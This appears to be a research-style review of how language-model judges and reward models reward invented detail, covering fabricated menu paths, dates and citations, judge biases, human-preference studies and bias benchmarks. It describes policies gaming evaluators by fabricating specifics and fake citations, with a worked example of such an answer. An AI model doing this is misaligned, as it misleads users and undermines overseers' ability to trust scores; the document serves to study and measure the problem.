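# Unsupported specificity as reward hacking: why evaluators reward invented detail, and how far consensus scoring corrects it

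## Judges, rewards and unsupported detail

Developers of language models usually use a second model to score answers rather than have people read every one. They use the scores to compare systems, choose which answer a user sees, or train the first model further. An answer with exact dates, names and settings often scores higher than a more cautious one, even when nothing supports those details. Selecting or training a model on such scores therefore rewards it for inventing detail, which is one form of reward hacking.

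In a hypothetical example, someone using a little-known note-taking program asks where to switch off automatic syncing, which the program's documentation does not cover. Answer A gives the path Settings > Advanced > Sync > Manual Mode, adds that the option was introduced in version 4.2 on 14 March 2023, and cites a support page called "Managing sync". The model invented the path, the date and the page. Answer B states that the documentation gives no location for the setting, that the account or sync area of the settings menu is the most likely place, and that the vendor's support desk can confirm it. The two answers are about equally long. B is better because a user who follows A will look for a menu that does not exist.

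*Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how Soundslice, a sheet music website, began to receive uploads of a plain-text guitar notation that it could not read. Its co-founder traced them to ChatGPT, which was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import that notation. The security company Trend Micro warns its customers about fabricated menu paths and configuration settings for its products, and adds that acting on one can break a working configuration.

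### Why Answer A wins when nobody checks

An evaluator can tell that A is wrong by opening the program, but not by reading the two texts alone. Naboulsi (2026) makes this point about references in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, arguing that a fabricated citation looks just as supported as a real one to anyone who does not look it up, and that most training and evaluation pipelines skip this check because of the effort it takes. The same applies to the menu path and the date.

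An evaluator who doesn't check A has to guess how likely it is to be right, and A can win even when it is probably wrong. Suppose a correct path is worth 1 to the user, a wrong path 0, and B's honest pointer 0.3. The evaluator will then prefer A if they think it is more than 30% likely to be right. If a wrong path counts as −1, because it wastes the user's time or damages a setup, the threshold rises to 65%. These values are arbitrary, but an evaluator who ignores the harm from a wrong detail will always set the threshold too low.

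Evaluators' instructions can also favour unsupported detail. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a scoring prompt that asks for a rating of the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each response. A does well on level of detail and B does badly, while accuracy is the one item that the evaluator cannot judge from the text alone. Even advice on spotting invented answers can favour A. Trend Micro lists vague steps with no menu path as a warning sign, on the grounds that real product instructions name specific items, which makes B look like the hallucination. The list also includes a sign that would catch A, a menu that the user cannot find in the product, but checking for it requires opening the product.

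### Policies, judges and reward models

The *policy* is the model that writes the answers. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. A *judge* is a language model that developers prompt or train to score, compare or rank answers.

A *reward model* does a narrower job. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for such models, describe the usual recipe. Developers collect pairs of answers in which a person or an automatic process has marked one as better. They then fit the model so that the gap between its two numbers predicts the choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for the two answers, the predicted probability that A is the preferred one is

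exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, this comes to about 73%. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so if the people who marked the pairs kept wrongly choosing answers like A, fitting the reward model raises the scores of such answers. The model then makes the same mistake on new questions that resemble the old ones.

A *reference-free judge* is given a question and an answer, but no correct answer or source to compare it with. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge can only assess whether an answer looks correct, so it will accept some plausible wrong answers, which a policy can learn to produce. A judge's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Most of Zhou's measurements come from mathematics and code, where a hidden answer key or a set of tests shows which answers are correct.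 Questions about obscure products rarely come with an answer key, so the same failure would be harder to notice there.

*Reward hacking* means gaining a higher score without the quality that the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which is what the developers want but cannot observe directly, from the proxy, which is the score they use in its place. The trouble starts when the two rank answers differently, as in the worked example, where B ranks above A on the true objective but below it on the proxy. Hacking itself begins when optimisation moves the policy towards answers that raise the proxy and lower the true objective.

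That last condition matters because a model that doesn't know the answer may fill the gap with a plausible menu path, with no score involved. One invented path therefore doesn't show reward hacking without evidence that the scoring caused it. Naboulsi concludes that fabricated citations "possibly, but not proven" meet that standard, since ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results.

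A biased score can do damage before any training takes place. In *best-of-N selection*, a policy writes N answers to one question, a judge or reward model scores them, and the system keeps the top one. Malik and colleagues point out that this changes only which answer is chosen and leaves the policy's weights as they were. Suppose a policy invents a menu path in one answer out of ten, independently each time, and the judge always ranks an answer with an invented path first. The user would see an invented path 10% of the time with one answer, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen, even though the policy invents paths at the same rate throughout.

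### One answer, a pair or a list

A judge can read answers singly (pointwise), in pairs (pairwise) or in a list (listwise), and the format affects how A and B fare. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) use these standard names in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

In the pointwise format, the judge reads and scores A and B separately. This takes little compute, but the scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a GPT-5 judge score responses from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. Two responses tied 67% of the time, and the top-scoring response shared its score with at least one other 99% of the time, so the judge often failed to identify a single best response for best-of-N selection.

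In pairwise judging, the judge compares A and B side by side and says which is better. The judge nearly always picks one, even when the prompt allows a tie, and Landesberg found that this recovered differences which the pointwise scores had hidden. However, irrelevant features of a response also sway pairwise verdicts more than pointwise scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and in 9% under pointwise scoring (which they call absolute scoring). In a separate test on responses matched for quality, pairwise verdicts tied in only 2 to 7% of cases, compared with 85 to 93% for pointwise scores, depending on the judge.

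These results probably reflect the same property. A scale that rarely separates two answers will rarely separate them for a bad reason, but it will also miss some good reasons. Pointwise scoring is not safe in general, since Wang, Zhang and Choi cite work in which it was more vulnerable to responses designed to fool the judge. The rewrites by Tripathi and colleagues changed style without adding invented facts, so the 35% does not estimate how often a made-up menu path would change a verdict.

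In listwise judging, the judge sees every candidate at once and either ranks them or scores each one. Judging four answers takes four pointwise calls, six pairwise comparisons, or one listwise call. The list gives the judge the most context, but it makes the task harder, and an answer's position has more influence on the verdict. Checking for that influence by swapping a pair takes one extra call, but four answers have 24 possible orders and seven have 5,040, so trying every order quickly becomes impractical.

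### What counts as unsupported specificity

*Unsupported specificity* is precise detail (such as a date, number, setting, name or source) that neither the available evidence nor the model's knowledge supports, whether or not it happens to be true.

Specificity is a property of the text alone. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) includes a prompt for measuring specificity, defined as concrete, verifiable and precise information. The model has to look for people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times without using outside knowledge, so "14 March 2023" counts the same whether the date came from a release note or was invented.

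Whether a detail is supported depends on evidence outside the text. *LLMpedia* (2026) gives its fact-checking model the example of a claim that a school opened in 1920. The verdict is "refuted" if the evidence puts the founding in 1850, and "insufficient" if the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art. The menu path in Answer A also counts as "insufficient", because the documentation neither confirms it nor rules it out.

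Evidence at hand is only one kind of support, since a model may also have learned the path in training. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, draws its main distinction here. It measures hallucination against the training data and the user's input, and factuality against the facts of the world. The two can come apart in either direction, as they do for the menu path:

| Where the path in the answer came from | Supported? | True? |
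|---|---|---|
| The current manual | Yes | Yes |
| An old manual in the training data; the vendor has since moved the setting | Yes | No |
| A guess that happens to be right | No | Yes |
| A guess at a menu that does not exist | No | No |

A lucky guess does no harm to the user who receives it, but the model produced it in the same way as an unlucky one, and the user can't tell them apart. A score that rewards lucky guesses therefore encourages guessing. The Soundslice case shows that an unsupported statement can later become true. ChatGPT falsely described an import feature, and Holovaty's company ended up building it, which made the same statement true.

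Studies that count only false details will therefore miss part of the problem. The labelling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) counts an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the reference answer or itself, or if it gets a specific, verifiable detail wrong. It does not count content that is merely absent from the reference, or answers that are wrong but vague. These rules are sensible for finding errors, but they let through a lucky guess or an invented date that the labeller has no way to refute.

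Judges are known to favour longer answers, and detailed answers are often longer, but A and B are about equally long and A still has the advantage. Experiments on detail also have to hold length constant, or they measure the preference for length instead. Naboulsi did this in a study of writing rather than judging answers, comparing prompts that asked for citations with prompts that asked only for an answer of matching length. The request for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 percentage points more than the request for length did, or by 12.6 points in the analysis as first registered.

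Confident tone is also separate from unsupported detail. An answer can be hedged and still contain an invented path, as in "It might be under Settings > Advanced > Sync, but I am not sure", or be assertive and fully supported, as in "The documentation does not give a location". Tone can sway a judge by itself. When Tripathi and colleagues tested assertive phrasing separately from wordiness and flattery, it flipped 35.5% of pairwise preferences.

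The user wanted supported detail. If the manual had printed the path, an answer that quoted it would be much better than B. Training that punishes every unsupported statement can also discourage useful detail. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that strict rewards for *grounding*, meaning support in a source that someone can check, improved support but also encouraged conservative answers that left out content the user had asked for. Training should reward *calibrated uncertainty*, meaning caution that matches how much is known. B meets this standard because it identifies what is unknown and still narrows the search. A reply that only said settings differ between programs and referred the user to the manual would be just as cautious but nearly useless.

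In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) sorted judges' errors into six types, including *concreteness bias*, the tendency to give more credit to answers with specific details such as cited authorities, numbers and complex terms. A related type, *empty reference bias*, appears when a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text, and the judge prefers a summary of the imaginary text to a reply that asks for the real one. Both terms describe the judge, whereas "unsupported specificity" describes the answer. It appears as an error pattern in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), who score the same list of answers in several orders. In cases that a single pass had got wrong, they found judges giving too much weight to polished answers with precise settings, dates or source claims that lacked solid support,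 on questions about product settings, particular websites and niche sources. They diagnose the pattern from examples and do not count how often it occurs.

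## Why people find precise detail convincing

Adding a detail to an answer can never make the whole answer more likely to be true. This follows from the *conjunction rule* of probability. For any two claims X and Y,

P(X and Y) ≤ P(X).

People often find an answer more believable when it includes precise details, even though adding details cannot make it more likely to be true. Whenever X and Y are both true, X is true, so the combination cannot be more likely than X alone. Answer A in the note-taking example combines a menu path, a version number, a date and the title of a support page, and each addition gives it another chance to be wrong.

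The chance that an answer contains an error can rise quickly as details are added. Suppose each detail has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. Two details are both right 64% of the time, three are all right 51% of the time, and five only 33% (0.8⁵). A reader who considers the details one at a time could think "probably right" five times and accept an answer that probably contains an error. The 33% figure depends on independence. If the model took all five details from one page, they might be right or wrong together, and the chance that all five are right would then be 80%, the highest it can be.

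### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group of people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked another group the same about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, so the second estimate should be at least as large. The median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for the wider class. Words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily. When students had a minute to list examples, they produced an average of 6.4 "ing" words and 2.9 words from the wider class.

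Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". A parallel problem described Bill, a dull man who was good at mathematics, and included the statements that he plays jazz and that he is an accountant who plays jazz. Some participants ranked the combined statement alongside its parts, while others saw either the combined statement or its parts. The combined statement received the higher average rank in all 12 comparisons. Even doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics made the error. When respondents saw only the two bank-teller statements, 85% chose the combined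 one, according to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011).

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to *representativeness*, or how well an outcome fits a mental picture. They had 88 other students rank the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and 85% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. That ranking is sensible when the question is about resemblance, but it is a mistake when the question is about probability.

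Precise details can also be convincing because they fit people's picture of what is typical. In one group of Stanford students, 68% said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of female Stanford students than weighing more than 135 pounds. But when another group was asked which was more common, 78% correctly chose weighing more than 135 pounds. An invented menu path can be convincing in the same way. Many users would expect to find a sync option under "Advanced", so a path that puts it there feels right before anyone has opened the program.

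Critics dispute how much of the Linda result is a reasoning error. Next to "bank teller and active feminist", the plain "bank teller" can sound like "bank teller who is not a feminist". If people read it that way, rating the feminist description as more likely isn't an error. The error is also much less common when researchers ask how many people out of a hundred fit each description. These objections apply less to the "ing" result, where people estimated counts and each group saw only one question. Similarly, someone rating an AI answer usually doesn't see the same answer with the date and version number removed.

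### When detail is a reasonable clue

People who know a subject can usually give particulars, and people who don't know it often stay vague to avoid being found wrong. A listener can therefore take detail as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Trusting a detailed speaker for this reason does not in itself break the conjunction rule, because the rule concerns how likely a set of claims is to be true, and the listener is also learning from the fact that the speaker offered them.

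Suppose half of a user's colleagues know where the sync setting is. Those who know give an exact path 80% of the time, and those who don't know give one 20% of the time. Among colleagues who give an exact path, the share who know the answer is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

The user is right to raise their confidence from 50% to 80%. But if colleagues who don't know the answer also give an exact path 80% of the time, the user's confidence should stay at 50%, because the user can't use the detail to distinguish them from colleagues who do know.

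A language model can produce an invented detail as easily as a real one, and it faces no social consequences when the detail turns out to be wrong. Its details are a useful sign of knowledge only if it gives fewer of them when it doesn't know the answer. Readers who have learned from human conversation to trust detail may keep trusting it even if the model doesn't do this.

Experiments on court testimony suggest that jurors draw inferences of this kind. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) gave mock jurors a civil case about an accident between a car and a pedestrian, with conflicting testimony from the two sides. The relative amount of detail on each side affected how credible jurors found the witnesses and what percentage of the negligence they assigned to each party.

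In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment published with a co-author the following year. College students read a summary of a criminal case in which a prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defence witness said it was someone else. The defence witness recalled the culprit dropping "a few store items" in the vague version, and a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi in the detailed one. When the prosecution witness said she could not remember the items, 47% of students who read the vague version voted guilty, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed one. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect.

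The jurors seem to have judged the witnesses' memories by the snacks they mentioned. They rated the defence witness's memory for the culprit's face as better in the detailed version, although remembering a can of Diet Pepsi is not the same as remembering a face. People who remember such details may even be less likely to identify the culprit correctly. Bell cites a 1981 experiment by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified a culprit correctly had less accurate memories of peripheral details. He also reports that minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty in four later studies, so the 41-point gap is not a general estimate of how persuasive detail is.

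The condition with the large gap resembles the choice between Answers A and B. Answer B states that the documentation gives no location, much as the prosecution witness admitted that she could not remember. A reader who compares the two answers may conclude that A comes from the better-informed source. Someone who read only A could not make that comparison.

Numerical precision can act as a similar signal. Jerez-Fernández and colleagues reported in 2014 that people take a more precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is more confident. In 1995, Yaniv and Foster described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, in which people accept some error in return for a more useful estimate. If a bridge opened in 1936, many readers would learn more from the incorrect estimate "between 1930 and 1935" than from the correct "between 1850 and 1950". This preference makes sense for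 quantities, where a close estimate is still useful, but less sense for menu paths or citations, since a support page with almost the right title may not exist.

### What people reward in AI answers

Early evidence on AI answers concerned tone. In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive model-written answers sounded and found that raters perceived fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. Since then, public voting sites have collected much larger sets of human preferences, including many for answers that cite sources.

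For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a site where the public put questions to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The models searched the web and linked to the pages they used. The researchers gathered more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks, then fitted the kind of choice model that reward models use, adding terms for the differences between the two answers in length, number of citations and other features. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win.

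The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. To test whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers took about 780 conversations, downloaded the cited pages and had a language model label each citation as supporting, contradicting or being irrelevant to the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either coefficient, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale has about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

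Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. If the labelling model sometimes mistook a supporting page for an irrelevant one, the coefficients for the two kinds of citation would move closer together even if users could tell the difference. Longer answers also have more room for citations, and length had its own coefficient of 0.33. The researchers describe their analysis as purely correlational. The safest conclusion is that irrelevant citations did not appear to lose an answer votes, although users could have clicked on every link.

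The number of citations mattered most when users asked for analysis, and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. The question about the sync setting is a request for practical guidance. Users may care less about references when they can try the instructions themselves. If so, the invented support page would help Answer A less than the invented path does.

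In a further comparison, the researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, with citation links switched off, and collected 544 votes. The two versions did about equally well overall, but users preferred the version with search for factual questions. The researchers attribute this preference to its precise data, dates and names, but their own measurements support that explanation only weakly. Answers to factual questions contained exact figures, dates or specifications 54% of the time with search and 41% without, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Search may also have made the answers more accurate, which would be a good reason to prefer them.

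Voters do not always punish caution. When the researchers entered the version without search on their own site, the search-enabled models beat it by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. Yet the search-enabled models stated limitations or uncertainties more often when asked to summarise information, in 72% of answers against 52%. Voters could have preferred them for their better information, despite the caveats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

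### Researchers as voters

The result was different when scientists voted on answers about their own fields. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour. Its platform also accepts votes from the wider scientific community. For each question, the system retrieved 30 passages from the scientific literature, and two models each used them to write an answer with citations. Another model then removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points.

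In Zhao and colleagues' sample of 3,000 votes, the coefficient was +0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the answer. The total number of citations hardly mattered (0.039). These voters therefore seem to have rewarded citations for fitting the text. However, Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, whereas the Search Arena analysis separated them. The researchers who voted may have noticed the contradictions but overlooked the irrelevant papers, and the combined coefficient would still be negative.

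The same voters liked detail. The team examined 200 votes between OpenAI's o3 and other leading models, and found that o3's strengths included fuller accounts of the cited papers and more precise terminology. "Lack of detail" was a common fault in the answers voters rejected. This preference is often sound, because researchers need the detail that comes from a retrieved paper.

One of the published examples shows how hard it is to check such detail by reading the answers alone. Two answers cite the same paper for the age at which the range of meanings in children's words starts to grow more slowly. Claude Opus 4 puts it at about 31 months and o3 at about 32. The accompanying analysis praises o3 for explaining how the paper measured word meanings and for giving the milestone, but does not mention that the two ages differ. Both may be roundings of one figure, but a reader would have to open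 the paper to find out.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, so their result is not independent evidence about a new group of people. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression in which baselines and effects can vary between groups, such as different subjects or pairs of answering models. The regression also controlled for answer length and for how much content one answer had that the other lacked. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the diversity of its sources raised it by 1.8 points.

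The negative effect of citation count need not contradict the slightly positive one from Zhao and colleagues, because the two analyses measure different things. The diversity measure is zero when every citation points to one source, and rises as the citations spread more evenly over more sources. If diversity stays fixed, additional citations largely repeat sources that the answer has already used. A simple count doesn't capture this repetition, since it is ten both for an answer that cites ten papers once each and for one that cites two papers five times each. The negative effect therefore shows a dislike of repetition more than of references.

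Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a second dataset with only 169 usable comparisons, judged by annotators with PhD-level expertise. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6.5 points, more diverse citations raised it by 11.7, and mismatched citations lowered it by 10.1. A citation was mismatched if a numbered marker in the text had no entry in the reference list, or if an entry had no marker. A careful reader can see this without opening any source, so the penalty does not show that annotators checked whether the cited papers supported the claims. An invented reference with both a marker and an entry would not count as a mismatch.

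### Expertise, task or method?

Expertise may explain the gap between the public's votes and the researchers' votes, since someone who knows a field may recognise that a cited paper is about something else. But expert voters sometimes favour a long list of references too. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes votes on ScienceArena, a different platform from SciArena, whose organisers invited PhD students and faculty to take part. Literature reviews with more citations consistently won more support, even when they discussed each reference only briefly. The paper calls this a "visual bias" and describes the number of citations as almost decisive when the difference in citations was large.

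That evidence is qualitative, with no coefficients to compare with the others, and the platform was also open to a broad public. A literature review is supposed to cover the literature, so marking down one with five references may be good judgment. Still, the result shows that experts don't always ignore the number of citations.

The evidence that the task matters is better, because the effect of citation count in Search Arena varied by question type within a single site. The setups also differed, since SciArena gave both models the same passages while the systems in Search Arena ran their own searches. More citations in Search Arena could reflect a wider search, and voters may have been rewarding what that search found as well as the look of the references.

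Some of the remaining difference comes from the studies' methods. In votes from one platform, citation count had a small positive effect in one analysis and a negative effect in another, depending on what else the statistical model included. The studies also used different language models to label citations, and grouped the labels differently. No study has yet shown the same answers to both experts and the general public, which would be necessary to measure the effect of expertise by itself. An experiment could test whether references themselves win votes by adding irrelevant ones to otherwise identical answers.

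### The same votes, cast by language models

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four language-model judges: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork, which its developers had trained specifically to judge answers. The human voters could open the cited sources, but the models received only the text. On the SciArena pairs, all four models favoured diverse citations by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the human voters. Skywork penalised extra citations by 12.8 points and Llama by 2.1, while the other two showed no significant effect.

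Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points, whereas Skywork and the human voters showed no reliable preference. On ResearchQA, however, people favoured longer answers by 21 points. Human readers penalised mismatched citations by 10 points, but none of the four judges penalised them significantly.

The researchers then put errors in the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair, but not in its text. Changing the publication years or shuffling the words in the titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Wrong past years lowered it more than future years did, although a future date is impossible and a wrong past date usually takes a search to detect. The judges reacted to the references, but not in proportion to how obviously wrong they were. Swapping the web addresses between references lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and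 significantly for just two of the judges, even though the links then led to the wrong pages.

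## How language-model judges respond to invented detail

To measure how often added detail makes a judge choose the wrong answer, researchers start with two answers, one known to be better. The judge compares them once as they are, and again after the researchers add detail or fake authority to the worse one. If the addition doesn't improve that answer, a judge that switches to it has made a mistake. The reference-list experiment by Hou and colleagues does not show how often added detail causes this mistake.

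Suppose one answer correctly places a setting under "Account", another wrongly places it under "Display", and a judge picks the first. The researchers then add a claim to the second answer that version 4.2 moved the setting there in March 2023. The second answer is still wrong, so an unbiased judge would still pick the first.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, count such reversals with the *bias sensitivity rate*:

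BSR = (originally correct verdicts that become wrong) / (all originally correct verdicts).

If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right and 8 of those 80 verdicts become wrong, its rate is 10%. The other 20 pairs do not count, because the judge may have got them wrong through lack of knowledge rather than a preference for detail. A judge can therefore have a low rate and still be inaccurate. The rate also includes some chance reversals, since many judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same pair.

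### A first test with 28 trials

Park and colleagues, who named concreteness bias in 2024, also built EvalBiasBench, a small test set of 80 response pairs covering six types of bias. Fourteen of the pairs concern concreteness, and each judge saw every pair in both orders, which makes 28 concreteness trials per judge. The researchers kept the longer response in each pair less than twice the length of the shorter one, so that length would not explain the results.

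GPT-4o chose the better response in 26 of the 28 trials and GPT-3.5 in 17. Auto-J, a model fine-tuned for judging, did so in 13, about as many as expected by chance.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias by training. They made 8,504 pairs of responses in which the worse one contained serious errors but had the qualities that judges tend to like. Llama 3 8B got 15 of the 28 concreteness trials right before this training, 26 after training on ordinary preference data, and 28 after training on both that data and the new pairs. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary data. In a separate reward model, adding the new pairs lowered the score from 28 to 26. Two trials can be a single pair shown in both orders, so these two-trial changes are weak evidence about concreteness.

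The same test set has 26 trials for empty reference bias, the preference for a response that discusses a text the user forgot to attach. These trials are closer to unsupported specificity because the worse response invents the text's content. GPT-4o chose correctly in only 13. Training Llama 3 8B on ordinary preferences lowered its score from 16 to 9, and adding the new pairs raised it to 24. The sample is small, but we would expect the drop if ordinary preference data rewarded answers that invent the missing content over answers that ask for it.

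### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues built a larger test called JudgeBiasBench, with 362 pairs for concreteness. They began with 500 pairs from a dataset of human preferences and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both responses in each pair, taking specific detail out of the better one and adding it to the worse one. In their example, the wrong response to a question about decimals says that 0.110 is "0.20 greater than 0.90". They kept only the pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing the rewritten responses, still agreed with the original human preference.

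They made 380 pairs in the same way for *authority bias*, adding citations or other references to the worse response. For *assertiveness bias* they made 351, adding confident phrasing to the worse response and removing it from the better one. They tested 18 judges, including seven reward models. The table lists the bias sensitivity rates for ten of the judges.

| Judge | Type | Concreteness | Authority | Assertiveness |
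|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | General-purpose | 1.4% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose | 1.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | General-purpose | 5.6% | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 10.0% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General-purpose | 45.5% | 28.2% | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | Fine-tuned for judging | 68.6% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| Auto-J 13B | Fine-tuned for judging | 75.1% | 42.4% | 45.5% |
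| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | Reward model | 7.9% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM | Reward model | 18.9% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base RM | Reward model | 38.2% | 11.7% | 20.6% |

Judges differ too much in how strongly they favour detail for a single figure to describe them all. Kimi-K2 judged about 286 of the original concreteness pairs correctly, and added detail reversed about four of those verdicts. Auto-J judged about 233 correctly, and added detail reversed about 175 of those verdicts.

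Accuracy on ordinary pairs does not show which judges have this bias. The Llama Base reward model and Kimi-K2 had similar accuracy on the original concreteness pairs (76% and 79%), but their bias sensitivity rates were 38.2% and 1.4%. This matters for training because developers often use small reward models that are cheap to run, and these can be much more susceptible to the bias than the best general-purpose judges.

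The low rates at the top of the table may understate how often those judges are misled. The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 138 of the 500 concreteness pairs. In some of them the rewrite may really have changed which response was better, but the check would also have removed any pair in which the added detail misled Gemini. If strong models tend to be misled by the same answers, the remaining pairs are unusually easy for them.

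The concreteness pairs also test whether judges prefer more detail, supported or not. The rewriting model added numbers and technical terms, and nobody checked each one against a source. The authority pairs come closer to testing invented detail. The published example cites volume 4 of a work called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* in support of a false sum.

### Fake citations

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how fake citations affect language-model judges as part of CALM, a framework covering 12 biases. To measure authority bias, they had a language model invent a book, a quotation or a web address to go with an answer, and six judges compared the answers before and after the fake citation was added. The judges kept between 66% (ChatGPT) and 87% (Claude 3.5) of their verdicts. Fake web addresses changed the fewest verdicts.

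Some of those changes were due to chance. When given unaltered pairs from the wider dataset twice, GPT-4 Turbo repeated 85.6% of its verdicts. It kept 84.6% when a fake citation was added, so the citation had almost no measurable effect on how often its verdicts changed. ChatGPT repeated 90.6% of its verdicts on unaltered pairs but kept only 66.2% after a fake citation was added, a difference of 24 points.

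More recent judges still have trouble with fake citations. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had a language model add one or two fabricated citations to each wrong answer. One wrong answer says that "Sokolov et al." documented in 2021 that phones die if charged past 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is close to guessing.

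These figures include questions that the judge would have got wrong without any citation, so they are not bias sensitivity rates and cannot be compared directly with the 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in JudgeBiasBench. The questions were also chosen to trick people, and the prompt told the judge to name the better answer without explaining its choice. Still, a judge that picks the false answer to one question in five would be a poor source of rewards for a model that can invent citations.

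### When a citation counts against an answer

A judge may also score answers lower for containing citations. Most tests would miss this because they add the fake citation to the worse answer, so a judge with this bias will choose the better answer more often and look robust, or even unusually accurate.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran the CALM tests in October 2026 and added a version with the citation on the better answer. They tested seven language-model judges, five from 2026, and eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. To correct for chance, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when a judge saw the same prompt again.

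The typed decision models were less likely to choose an answer when it had a citation. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The models were reacting to the citation in both cases, so the rise does not show better judgment. The 2026 language-model judges were also biased when the citation was on the better answer, and judges' reactions to citations had not weakened since 2024.

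The judges' distrust may not have been a mistake. All the citations were fake and some were implausible, so a careful human might have marked the answer down too. Only a test with real citations could show whether these judges can tell good sources from bad ones.

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) did include real citations in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, but they tested how models respond to claims rather than how judges compare answers. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts that combine true or false claims with real or fabricated citations in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Seven models responded to the prompts, and a second model, given the correct labels, decided whether each response was an error.

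Fabricated citations increased errors most when the claim was true, by 3 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on 32% of true claims without a citation and 47% with a fabricated one. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered its error rate by 6.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini showed the same pattern.

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a response to authority. A simpler explanation for these three models would be that a citation makes them more likely to reject any claim, which would produce more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones. By contrast, two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim.

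The models do not seem to have been detecting fabrication, because real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, and the prestige of the invented journal made no consistent difference. The comparison is imperfect because the "real" citations for general-knowledge claims came from papers on other subjects, so the models may have been reacting to that mismatch.

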